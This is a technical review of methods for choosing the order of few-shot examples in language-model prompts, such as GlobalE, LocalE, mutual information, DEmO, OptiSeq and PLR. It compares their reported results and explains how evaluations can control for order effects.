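3. Take the review out of each continuation and discard the label. Pool the reviews from all 24 orders into one probing set.
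4. For each order, have the model label every review in the probing set, with the examples in that order.
5. Calculate an entropy score from those predictions and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy probing discards the generated labels because they may be wrong, and keeps the reviews as unlabelled inputs. Every order is scored on the same pool of reviews, so no order can score better just because its texts were easier.

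Sampling at a temperature of 2 makes the generated texts more varied. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token with the probability it has computed. At 2, it first takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, so a token that was 16 times as likely as another becomes only 4 times as likely. Lu and colleagues also blocked repeated word sequences.

The generated texts are often odd. For SST-2, the 1.5B GPT-2 produced "not sure where to even begin", which could pass for a snippet of a review. But for TREC, where every input should be a question, it produced "Whales can hold 4 gallons." An odd text can still reveal that an order biases the model toward one label, as long as the model has the same bias on real inputs.

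If each continuation yields one usable text, 24 orders produce 24 probes. Labelling these probes under every order takes 576 predictions, while testing every order on a development set of 256 reviews takes 6,144.

Step 1 sometimes needs a random draw because a dataset like DBPedia can have too many orders to try them all. Lu and colleagues describe its prompts as "1-shot", but a single example has only one order. In *LAMPO*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024) take the term to mean one example per class, which would give 14 examples and about 87 billion orders. This reading also fits GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, since 14 entries of about 65 tokens each take up most of it.

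### GlobalE and LocalE

Both scores use entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread. For shares p₁ to p_k that add up to one, the entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_k ln p_k).

Entropy is zero when one label's share is 1 and the rest are 0. It is highest when all k labels have equal shares, where it reaches ln k nats. This maximum is 0.693 for two labels and 2.639 for DBPedia's 14.

GlobalE (global entropy) calculates the share of the probing set that the model assigns to each label, then scores the order by the entropy of those shares. Lu and colleagues use this score because most bad orders in their tests made the model predict one label far too often, which gives a low GlobalE.

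LocalE (local entropy) uses the probabilities behind the predictions. If Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's label probabilities for probe i, and there are N probes, then

LocalE = (H₁ + … + H_N) / N.

Lu and colleagues argue that a model that is extremely confident about every probe is probably not behaving as intended. Its confidence is at least poorly calibrated, and it may also be bad at telling the classes apart.

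Suppose there are ten probes and two labels. Under order A, the model predicts Positive for five probes and Negative for five, always giving its chosen label a probability of 0.99. Under order B, it predicts Positive for nine and Negative for one, always with a probability of 0.8. The calculations are:

- GlobalE for A: −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693
- GlobalE for B: −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325
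- LocalE for A: −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056
- LocalE for B: −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500.

Each metric selects the order with the higher score, so GlobalE selects A and LocalE selects B. The user therefore has to decide which metric to rely on.

GlobalE barely distinguishes between mild imbalances. A 6-to-4 split scores 0.673, only 0.020 below an even one, while going from 8-to-2 to 9-to-1 lowers the score by 0.175. With 24 probes and two labels, the score can take only 13 different values, so some of the 24 orders must tie. GlobalE is better suited to ruling out orders that produce very lopsided predictions than to ranking the good ones.

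Both scores also need a fixed list of labels. Bhope and colleagues point out that the scores do not extend to tasks where the model generates free text, such as a worked solution or a sequence of commands.

### Results on eleven tasks

Lu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 13% for GlobalE and 9.6% for LocalE. Relative improvement is the gain divided by the starting accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 56.5% is a 13% improvement. The averages over all 66 combinations of model and task in their results are somewhat lower, at 10.8% and 8.0%. Without the 175B model, the averages are 12.7% and 9.4%, close to the published figures, so Lu and colleagues may have left that model out.

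The next table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over the eleven tasks. The oracle is again the mean of the best four orders.

| Model | Mean accuracy of all orders | Gain with LocalE | Gain with GlobalE | Gain with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 51.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 50.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 57.5 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 61.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
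| GPT-3 2.7B | 62.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 80.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Overall, GlobalE achieved about half of the oracle's gain, which is a good result for a method without labels, especially since part of the oracle's gain is luck. The 175B model had the least to gain. It also had only 12 candidate orders per set, so keeping four meant keeping a third.

Individual results vary a great deal. This table shows accuracy in percent for some of the best and worst.

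| Task | Model | All orders | LocalE | GlobalE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| SST-2 | GPT-3 175B | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Subj | GPT-2 0.3B | 54.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| DBPedia | GPT-2 0.3B | 51.7 | 47.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| TREC | GPT-2 0.1B | 49.2 | 48.0 | 46.1 | 58.1 |
| CB | GPT-2 0.3B | 50.2 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 62.5 |
| CB | GPT-3 175B | 75.1 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 83.0 |

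On SST-2, GlobalE closed more than three quarters of the gap between the 1.5B GPT-2's baseline accuracy and its oracle accuracy. It also cut the reported standard deviation from 10.8 to 3.9 points, so a user would be less likely to get a very bad order.

Lu and colleagues call the method a safe option that brings a marginal improvement at worst. That is nearly true of GlobalE, which did worse than the average order in only 3 of the 66 cases, by at most 3.1 points. LocalE did worse than average in 14. Most of its losses were small, but on DBPedia it lowered the 0.3B model's accuracy by 4.6 points, while GlobalE raised it by 6.6. With DBPedia's 14 labels, high uncertainty may simply mean the model has not identified the classes.

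No score can find a good order if none exists. On CB and RTE, another task about whether one statement follows from another, the GPT-2 models did little better than always giving the most frequent label, and selecting an order barely helped. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model must already have some ability at the task for selection to help.

The method worked with other templates too. On SST-2, choosing orders by either score raised the accuracy of all four GPT-2 models with all four templates, and GlobalE's gains ranged from 1.5 to 17.7 points.

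Using only the top order usually worked well, but the method keeps four because preliminary experiments suggested that this gave more stable results across tasks. Judging that stability presumably required labelled data, so the method's design may involve a little of the tuning that Perez and colleagues object to. The published accuracy is the average over the four orders, which is what a user can expect from picking one of them at random.

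### Splitting the four examples instead

The most direct alternative to entropy probing is to use some of the prompt's own examples as a small validation set. Lu and colleagues split the four SST-2 examples in half and kept the four prompts that did best on the held-out half. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | All orders | Split examples | LocalE | GlobalE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
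| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 | 71.4 | 76.7 | 81.8 |

Splitting helped all four models a little, but both entropy scores did better for each one, probably because two held-out reviews are too few to compare prompts reliably. With any prompt, the model can only get none, one or both of them right, so many prompts tie, and one lucky guess can move a bad prompt to the top. The probing set has no labels, but it is large enough to show when a model is predicting negative for nearly everything.

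### High entropy without accuracy

The main objection is that an order can score near the maximum of 0.693 on both measures when the model is only guessing. Suppose that under some order the model cannot distinguish positive reviews from negative ones and gives the positive label a probability close to 0.5 on every probe, sometimes just above and sometimes just below. GlobalE is close to its maximum because the predictions split about evenly between the two labels. LocalE is also close to its maximum because the two labels are almost equally probable on every probe, even though accuracy is about 50%.

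GlobalE depends only on how many probes the model assigns to each label, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. Flipping every prediction between Positive and Negative leaves the score unchanged. With five positive and five negative probes, an order scores 0.693 whether the model labels all ten correctly or all ten incorrectly.

A high GlobalE removes the limit that one-sided predictions put on accuracy. On a balanced test, an order that yields an even split of predictions across labels could still have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

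Another problem with LocalE is that it penalises even justified confidence. Order A in the example above might be right about all ten probes, and its LocalE would still be 0.056. Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* that the criterion implicitly pushes each prediction towards equal probabilities. When Bhope and colleagues used LocalE as a baseline, they chose the order with the median entropy instead of the highest, to balance the model's confidence.

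*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares several such scores. One of them, mutual information, combines the two ideas in a way that avoids rewarding guesswork. It averages the label probabilities over all the inputs, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts LocalE. The result is high when predictions are even overall but confident on each input. Order A would score 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637, order B 0.573 − 0.500 = 0.073, and the guessing model about zero. But mutual information still can't distinguish right labels from wrong ones, because swapping the labels doesn't change it either.

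### When the classes are uneven

GlobalE also gives the highest score to evenly spread predictions when the correct labels are uneven. In the 56 CB items that Yang and colleagues used, the three labels make up 41%, 50% and 9%. A model that got every item right would have a GlobalE of 0.929. A model that gave each label to a third of the items would get the maximum of 1.099, but could get at most 76% of them right.

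Whether this matters depends on the class balance of the probing set, not the test set. If the probes contain equal numbers of each class, a model given an accurate order predicts the classes evenly on them and can still predict unevenly on an uneven test set. Qin and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that the probes are balanced, because the model generates them under many different orders, which together should not strongly favour any label.

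That assumption can fail even when the task is balanced. *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* notes that it may be hard to ensure a generated probing set is balanced. If 70% of the probes are positive, an order that labels them all correctly scores 0.611. An order that wrongly labels 20% of the probes negative and gets the rest right splits the set evenly and scores 0.693, so entropy probing prefers the less accurate order.

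Xu and colleagues applied GlobalE to real unlabelled texts instead of generated ones. The objection to favouring even predictions applies fully here, because these texts have the same mix of classes as the task. Xu and colleagues warn that forcing even predictions can lower accuracy on imbalanced data.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that uneven classes weaken the method. They list three of their eleven tasks as unbalanced, namely TREC, CB and the five-label SST-5. GlobalE achieved 30% of the oracle's gain on those three, compared with 57% on the other eight, and two of its three losses were on the unbalanced tasks. But three tasks are too few to separate the effect of uneven classes from other differences, such as the number of labels. All three have more than two labels, while most of the other eight have only two.

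### Why it could still work in 2021

GlobalE is useful if the orders differ mainly in how strongly they bias the model towards one label. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the biases they found in GPT-3 typically just shift its output distribution. If the model separates positive from negative reviews about equally well under every order, the best order is the least biased one, and on a balanced probing set it also produces the most even predictions.

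A simple model shows how closely accuracy and GlobalE can then correlate. Suppose that without a lean, the log-odds of Positive are normally distributed, with a mean of +1.5 for positive reviews and −1.5 for negative ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A lean adds the same amount to the log-odds of every review.

| Lean | Predicted Positive | Accuracy | GlobalE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 93% | 0.693 |
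| 1 | 65% | 84% | 0.647 |
| 2 | 85% | 65% | 0.430 |
| 3 | 97% | 53% | 0.146 |

The order with the highest GlobalE is also the most accurate, and finding it requires no labels. As the model leans more towards one label, it becomes very confident about most reviews, so LocalE falls too, but more slowly than GlobalE. That may be one reason why LocalE did less well in Lu and colleagues' tests.

Two other studies found a similar link in real models, although neither used generated probes. Xu and colleagues tested the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open model, on SST-2. Orders tended to be more accurate when the model's average label probabilities were close to the true mix of labels. *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* covers every subset and order of four examples and measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the labels on a content-free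 input. Prompts that produced a more even split were generally more accurate, though not for the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

How well the method works therefore depends on what kind of bad orders a model has. Suppose that 12 of 24 orders give even predictions and 85% accuracy. Ten make the model predict one label almost every time, with 52% accuracy, and two make it guess at random, with 50% accuracy. The average is 68.3%, and removing the ten one-sided orders raises it to 80.0%. Suppose instead that only two orders are one-sided and ten lead to guessing. Removing the one-sided orders then raises the average only from 67.7% to 69.1%. The ten orders that lead to guessing remain, and because their predictions are so even, they could take all four top places.

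## Do entropy probing and later methods find good orders when others test them?

LocalE ranks an order higher when the model is less confident about each input. Two scores that other researchers proposed soon afterwards reward confidence instead, even though all three are meant to find accurate prompts without labels.

One is mutual information, which measures how much the model's answer depends on the input. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used it to choose between prompt templates. The formula is

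H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the average label probabilities, and H(Y|X) is LocalE. Subtracting LocalE gives a template a higher score when the model is more confident. H(Y) serves the same purpose as GlobalE, but it is calculated from the probabilities themselves instead of from counts of the most probable label for each input.

Sorensen and colleagues reward confidence because they expect GPT-3 to be well calibrated, meaning it is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. If so, a prompt that makes the model more confident should also make it more accurate. The argument fails for a prompt that strongly favours one label, because the model can be very confident and still wrong on about half the inputs. They include H(Y) to rule out such prompts.

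If all the candidate orders produce equally even predictions, H(Y) is the same for each, and ranking by mutual information exactly reverses the ranking by LocalE. But the two scores can favour the same order when orders differ mainly in how far they push the model towards one label. In the previous section's simple model, raising the lean from 0 to 3 lowers LocalE from 0.46 to 0.27 and mutual information from 0.23 to 0.10, so both scores are highest for the order with no lean, which is also the most accurate.

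Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates for each of eight tasks and used mutual information to select one per task. On the 175B GPT-3, the selected template closed on average 90% of the gap between the mean accuracy and the best. The method was less reliable on smaller models. The templates differed in wording, so these results don't show how well mutual information ranks example orders.

The other score that rewards confidence is description length, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023 for ordering examples. It is based on the number of bits needed to send the correct label to someone who has the model's probabilities. The higher the probability the model gives that label, the fewer bits are needed. Because the correct label is unknown, the method has to approximate this number. In the version that Yang and colleagues give, it selects the prompt with the lowest entropy separately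 for each test input. If an order made the model almost certain of the same label on every input, the method would therefore select that order every time.

### The scores on the same prompts

Yang and colleagues compared these scores and several others on 13 datasets, with 100 templates for each. In their main results, for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, GlobalE did best of the existing methods, selecting templates that averaged 87.8% of the best template's score. LocalE did worse than random choice, since its selections scored below the average of all 100 templates.

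No score was best on every dataset. GlobalE and description length did best when the classes were balanced, and mutual information did best when they were not. Yang and colleagues then combined GlobalE with description length into a score that favors predictions that are evenly spread across classes overall and confident on each input. This raised the figure from 87.8% to 95.0%.

Their use of macro F1 probably helped GlobalE. This measure scores each label on its missed cases and false alarms, then averages over the labels. On a balanced two-label task, a model that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 33%, while random guessing scores about 50% on both. Macro F1 therefore penalises one-sided predictions more than random guessing, and GlobalE is good at detecting one-sided predictions.

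These prompts contained no solved examples. Yang and colleagues say they also ran the comparison on different orders of examples and saw a similar overall trend, but they don't give the numbers.

### GlobalE and LocalE on real texts

Xu and colleagues ran the closest outside test of the 2021 method, using both scores in their original direction to choose orders. Like Lu and colleagues, they kept the best four of 24 orders for each of five sets of examples. They used eight examples per prompt and 256 real unlabelled texts instead of generated ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 13 classification tasks. The last column is for orders chosen using the correct labels of the 256 texts.

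| Model | All orders | LocalE | GlobalE | Choice with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.8B | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 52.2 | 56.7 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 69.5 | 69.6 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 70.8 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 75.5 |
| OPT 13B | 65.8 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

The results for GPT-2 support the original findings. Both scores raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 points, and LocalE did slightly better than GlobalE. On the two LLaMA models, GlobalE still raised accuracy by more than two points, but LocalE barely raised it. Neither helped much on OPT 13B, but choosing the order using labels gained five points there, so better orders were available.

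Xu and colleagues' averages don't support their warning about uneven classes. On the tasks they list as imbalanced, GlobalE gained 2.6 points with LLaMA 13B and 1.1 with OPT 13B, both larger gains than on the balanced tasks. This is weak evidence either way, because their imbalanced group includes Subj and DBPedia, whose classes are about equally common in the original datasets.

### Later methods

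**Matching a known label mix.** Xu and colleagues' own method replaces GlobalE's preference for even predictions with a preference for the right proportions. It averages the model's label probabilities over the unlabelled texts and compares the result with the true share of each label. If the average probability of label y is p(y) and its true share is q(y), the method selects the orders with the smallest value of

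sum over labels of p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose that 20% of the texts are positive. An order with an average positive probability of 25% scores 0.007, and one with 50% scores 0.223, so the method selects the first, whereas GlobalE would probably select the second.

If the true label proportions are unknown, the method assumes that all labels are equally common, which is the same as ranking orders by H(Y). With the 0.8B GPT-2, accuracy under this ranking was within 0.3 points of LocalE's on 12 of the 13 tasks. The two scores probably selected mostly the same orders, as we would expect if the orders differed mainly in how strongly they biased the model toward certain labels. But on LLaMA 13B, H(Y) reached 73.1% and LocalE 70.6%.

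With the true mix of classes, accuracy was 74.0% on LLaMA 13B and 69.6% on OPT 13B, close to what choosing with labels achieved. But some of this gain is hard to explain. The four classes of AG News are equally common, so knowing the mix should add very little, yet it raised the 1.5B GPT-2's accuracy on that task from 66.0% to 75.9%, almost the 76.8% reached with labels. In a random sample of 256 texts, each class's share would typically be within about three points of 25%, which seems too small a difference to explain a gain of about ten points. The two versions of the method may have differed in some other way.

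A simpler version needs no extra texts. It gives the model an empty input after the examples and selects the orders that give the most even label probabilities. Contextual calibration uses the same kind of query, but to correct an order's bias toward some labels rather than to avoid heavily biased orders. The simpler version gained 0.4 points on LLaMA 13B and 1.0 on OPT 13B.

DEmO, which Guo and colleagues published in 2024, chooses an order for each test item. It first discards orders that favour one label on content-free inputs. Then, for each test item, it selects the remaining order with the highest influence score. Bhope and colleagues describe this score as the probability of a label under one order minus the average probability of that label across the orders.

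Suppose three orders remain, and they give Positive probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for a review. The average is 0.57, so the first order has an influence of 0.33 on Positive. The other two predict Negative with a probability of 0.6, only 0.17 above the Negative average of 0.43. If the score uses the label that each order predicts, DEmO selects the first order and answers Positive, even though the other two favour Negative. This is sensible if the first order helps the model use evidence that it misses with the others, but DEmO could also select an order that makes the model unusually confident in a wrong answer.

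OptiSeq, a method by Bhope and colleagues, also chooses an order separately for each test item. With three examples, the model answers the question under all six orders. OptiSeq then removes the examples from the prompt, keeps the instructions, and computes the log probability the model assigns to each answer, summed over the answer's tokens. It selects the order whose answer scores highest.

The idea is that a model tends to be about equally confident in right and wrong answers when the examples that led to them are still in the prompt, and that removing the examples makes the answers easier to tell apart. In effect, OptiSeq chooses between answers more than between orders. If five orders lead to "sports" and one to "business", it returns "business" whenever the model gives that label a higher probability without examples. Its success therefore depends on how well the model does the task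 with instructions alone, and any fixed preference for certain label words can affect the result. Summing log probabilities also favours shorter answers, because every extra token lowers the total.

Bhope and colleagues report gains over random orders that average 10.5 points on sequences of API calls and about 6 points on classification. However, their results for ToolBench, one of the API collections, may contain an error in the row for either the 8B or the 70B version of Llama 3. The 70B version scored 14.25 or 14.26 points higher than the 8B version with each of the six methods they compared, and separate measurements would almost never produce such a constant difference.

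OptiSeq scales poorly to more examples, because it tries every order and five examples already have 120. A faster version always puts the example most similar to the question first and tries only the orders of the rest. It did better than random orders but worse than the full method. With three examples, trying all six orders adds only a modest delay if the model processes them together. On Bhope and colleagues' hardware, one prompt took 13.4 seconds and a batch of six took 16.9.

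**Learning which orders tend to do well.** *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses labelled data to learn a probability distribution over orders, called a Plackett–Luce model. The model gives each example a weight and fills each position in turn by picking at random from the remaining examples, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If examples A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the order ABC has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%, and CBA has 1/7 × 2/6, or 5%.

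All the weights start equal. In each of 15 rounds, PLR draws 15 orders, measures their accuracy on labelled data and shifts the weights towards the best three. After the last round, it draws ten orders from the learned distribution and keeps the one that does best on separate labelled data. A single set of weights can express that example A should come early, but not that example B should come second only if A comes first. One version, PLR-4, therefore mixes four sets of weights.

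The next table shows what each method needs to choose an order. For methods that test a fixed list of candidate orders, the figures assume 24 candidates, except in the last row, where the labelled search by Li and colleagues tests 128.

| Method | Data besides the examples | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalE or LocalE, as in 2021 | None | 24 generated texts and 576 predictions |
| Label matching, empty input | None | 24 |
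| Label matching, real texts | 256 unlabelled texts, and the label mix if known | 6,144 |
| DEmO | None | At least 24, plus one per remaining order for every test item |
| OptiSeq, three examples | None | 12 for every test item |
| PLR | 1,000 labelled items | Up to 182,000 |
| Labelled search | 1,000 labelled items | 128,000 |

The figure for PLR assumes that each of its 225 training evaluations uses all 800 items set aside for training, and that the last ten evaluations use the other 200. DEmO and OptiSeq choose an order for each question, so they need little compute for a few questions but a lot for a service that answers many. The other methods choose an order once and use it for every question. OptiSeq also needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

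### A test on two newer models

Batorski and Swoboda compared most of these methods on five classification tasks, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used five sets of examples for each prompt size. The table shows average accuracy in percent with 4 and 32 examples. "Unordered" means one arbitrary order per set, and "best of random orders" means the sampled order that did best on labelled data.

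| Method | Qwen, 4 | Qwen, 32 | Llama, 4 | Llama, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered | 71.24 | 74.25 | 70.71 | 76.29 |
| GlobalE | 71.15 | 74.04 | 71.71 | 77.18 |
| LocalE | 72.19 | 74.66 | 72.31 | 75.04 |
| Label matching, mix unknown | 72.47 | 75.74 | 72.47 | 76.32 |
| Label matching, mix known | 72.26 | 75.55 | 73.19 | 78.25 |
| DEmO | 72.33 | 75.61 | 71.45 | 77.78 |
| Best of random orders | 73.59 | 75.95 | 73.31 | 78.03 |
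| PLR-4 | 74.08 | 76.77 | 73.53 | 79.92 |

In this test, GlobalE made no difference on Qwen and raised Llama's accuracy by about one point. LocalE raised accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.6 points in three of the four columns and lowered it by 1.3 in the other. The methods that used labelled data did better, except on Llama with 32 examples, where label matching with a known mix slightly beat the best of the random orders.

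Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the standard deviation across orders is 3 points on each task, using one arbitrary order per set gives the average accuracy without ordering a standard error of 0.6 points over 25 sets. A gap of 0.1 points between GlobalE and no ordering is therefore no evidence that GlobalE helps. GlobalE's advantage on Llama is more convincing because it was between 0.8 and 1.2 points at all four prompt sizes tested.

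The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With four examples on Qwen, PLR-4 raised accuracy by 7.2 points on Subj and 4.7 on TREC, but by less than one point on each of the other three tasks. On two-way film reviews, Qwen already scored 90.2% without an ordering method, so a better order could add little.

PLR's advantage over random search is hard to interpret when the prompt has four examples. Batorski and Swoboda say that both methods sampled the same number of orders. If that number was 235, the random search almost certainly tried all 24 possible orders, including the one that PLR selected. Yet on GSM8K, with the same Qwen model, PLR-4 scored 40.9% and the order chosen by random search scored 36.1%. Either the random search tried fewer than 235 orders, or it chose the wrong one using its labelled data. With 32 examples, no search can cover more than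 a tiny fraction of the orders, so learning from earlier draws could plausibly help. PLR-4 led random search at that size by 0.8 points on Qwen and 1.9 on Llama.

### The same name for different scores

It is doubtful whether the GlobalE and LocalE rows test the 2021 method at all. Batorski and Swoboda describe both scores as favouring confident predictions, and they define GlobalE as the average entropy over the inputs and LocalE as the lowest entropy on any single input. Bhope and colleagues' median-entropy version of LocalE also differs from the original because it uses only the test item.

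| Study | Order that LocalE selects | Order that GlobalE selects | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Highest average entropy | Most even predictions | Generated by the model |
| Yang and colleagues | Highest average entropy | Most even predictions | Test inputs |
| Xu and colleagues | Highest average entropy | Most even predictions | Real unlabelled texts |
| Bhope and colleagues | Median entropy | Not tested | The test item |
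| Batorski and Swoboda | Lowest entropy on any one input | Lowest average entropy | A probing set |

If Batorski and Swoboda's code follows their description, the method they call GlobalE is the original LocalE with its ranking reversed, and their comparison doesn't include the original GlobalE. Their version would give an excellent score to an order that made Qwen almost certain that every sentence was subjective.

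In the simple model where orders differ only in their lean, selecting the lowest average entropy would pick the worst order. But in their results on Subj, where the choice of order mattered most, Qwen scored higher with this version of GlobalE (68.5%) than without ordering (65.9%). This suggests that either the code uses a different rule from the description, or few orders gave these newer models a strong lean.

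Bhope and colleagues used DEmO's influence score as a baseline but left out the method's first stage, which discards biased orders. This baseline beat random orders by about 2.5 points on classification, but the full method might do better or worse.

Xu and colleagues' experiment is therefore the best outside evidence on how well the 2021 scores choose an order. It can't show how well the complete procedure works, because it used real texts instead of texts written by the model itself. Yang and colleagues and Bhope and colleagues didn't use generated texts either. The original procedure still lacks a clear independent test on newer models.

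### Searching with labelled data

The direct alternative is to try many orders on labelled questions and keep the best. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders of each set of examples on 1,000 development questions. They then compared the chosen order's accuracy on 500 separate test questions with that of the oracle, the order that did best on those test questions. In classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach 98% of the oracle's accuracy, and 128 orders reached 99%. For tasks where the model writes out an answer, they report more than 95%.

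These percentages overstate the benefit of choosing an order, because an average order already scores close to the oracle. The next table gives averages over the models and tasks for which Li and colleagues list full results with 128 orders. The classification tasks are DBPedia and two sets of New York Times articles, and the other tasks are GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

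| Tasks | Average order | Selected order | Oracle | Average as share of oracle | Selected as share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 54.2 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 91% | 98% |
| Written answers | 31.5 | 33.3 | 35.3 | 89% | 94% |

A more informative figure is the share of the possible gain that the search achieved:

(selected − average) / (oracle − average).

This is 83% for classification and 48% for written answers. The search gained 4.6 points on classification and 1.8 on written answers. The test questions were not used to choose the order, so lucky scores did not inflate these gains.

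The oracle benefits from luck, so even a perfect search would probably not match it. If 128 orders were equally good, and any two gave different results, one right and one wrong, on 10% of questions, the best order would still score about 2.6 points above average by chance on a 500-question test. The oracle's 3.8-point lead over an average written-answer order may therefore be mostly noise, and the search may have found most of the real improvement.

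The gains also varied widely. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on DBPedia rose from 32.6% to 63.7%, which was almost a fifth of the total gain in classification. Gemma 7B's accuracy on the same task fell from 84.7% to 83.8%, so the selected order was slightly worse than an average one.

A smaller search may be enough, because accuracy stopped improving after about 250 development questions and classification needed no more than 32 orders. If both reductions work together, the search takes 8,000 predictions, not many more than the 6,144 that Xu and colleagues needed to calculate GlobalE on real texts. The main extra work is then labelling 250 questions. Someone who has those labels could also use them to choose better examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the choice of examples affected accuracy at least as much as their order in most models.

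## How should an evaluation or a choice experiment guard against order effects?

The main safeguards are to vary the order of the examples and to test any chosen order on questions that weren't used to choose it. Without them, researchers can mistake a model's tendency to favour the last label for a real preference, or the effect of a lucky order for a better model.

### A preference that comes from the last example

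Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model prefers option A to option B. Each prompt shows four example choices, two answered A and two answered B, and then asks the model to choose. In this invented case, the content of the options contributes 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing A, and the last example adds 1.0 if its answer is A or subtracts 1.0 if its answer is B.

If every prompt ends with an example that chose A, the model chooses A 80% of the time (log-odds of 1.4), although the content alone would lead it to do so only 60% of the time. Even a model with no preference would choose A 73% of the time.

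The remedy is to balance the last label, so that half of the prompts end on A and half on B. The log-odds are 1.4 in the first half and −0.6 in the second, and their mean is the content effect:

(1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4.

The experimenter should average the log-odds, not the percentages. The model chooses A 80% of the time in one half and 35% in the other. Averaging those percentages gives 58%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.32.

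Order effects can distort a comparison between two conditions even when both use the same order. Suppose the content effect, in log-odds, is 0.4 in one condition and 0 in the other. Without any pull from the order, the model would choose A 60% and 50% of the time. With a pull of 3.0 towards A in both conditions, it chooses A 97% and 95% of the time, and most of the difference disappears.

Balancing the last label doesn't remove other biases. If the model is biased toward the letter A, the results will still show this as a preference for the option's content, so the experimenter should also swap the names of the two options in half of the prompts. Earlier examples can also bias the answer. Using all six label patterns equally often puts each label in each position half of the time.

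Balancing fails when order and content interact. Suppose the content raises the log-odds from 1.0 to 1.8 after an A but leaves them at −1.0 after a B. The two results still average 0.4, but the content doesn't add 0.4 in either kind of prompt.

The two measurements alone can't reveal this interaction, because a constant content effect of 0.4 with a pull of 1.4 would produce the same numbers. A control question with two identical options can help, because it has no content effect. If its log-odds are 1.0 after an A and −1.0 after a B, the content must be adding 0.8 in the first case and nothing in the second. The experimenter should then report both values instead of their mean. Such interactions are plausible, since Jiao and colleagues found that the harm from a corrupted example depended on its position.

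### How many orders to run

If accuracy has a standard deviation of σ points across orders, the mean of n random orders has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96σ/√n. For a margin of 2 points, the experimenter needs

n = (1.96σ / 2)².

| Standard deviation across orders | Random orders needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 24 |
| 10 points | 96 |

Li and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 1.97 points, so four orders would often be enough for current models. But for Llama 3 8B on DBPedia it was 8.8 points, which would require 74 orders.

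An experimenter rarely knows the standard deviation in advance, and four orders give a poor estimate of it. If four orders have an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, the margin is 3.2 points when that uncertainty is included. Bringing the margin below 2 points takes seven orders.

With four examples, the simplest solution is to run all 24 orders, which removes the sampling error from order. Stopping early saves little, because with a standard deviation of 10 points across orders, a 2-point margin of error still requires about 20 of the 24.

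Trying more orders does not reduce the standard error that comes from the test questions, which is 1.8 points for 500 questions at 80% accuracy. The results also apply only to the examples in the prompt, so a general claim about the model requires testing several sets of examples.

A design that needs fewer predictions gives every question its own random order. With 500 questions, it samples 500 orders using only 500 predictions. Each answer is either right or wrong, so random ordering adds a standard error of at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. If the standard deviation of accuracy across orders were 10 points, using a single fixed order would add a standard error of 10 points.

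This design estimates average accuracy well but does not show how much accuracy varies between fixed orders. Someone who plans to use one fixed prompt for every question still needs to test that prompt.

Whether order needs this much care depends partly on the number of examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how well models detect illicit promotion, found that order mattered most in two-label tasks with very few examples. It recommends controlling the order or averaging results over several orders for those tasks, and says systems can safely ignore order with moderate or large numbers of examples. However, grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy in the same study when there were 32 or more, so ignoring order is safe only if examples with different labels are mixed together.

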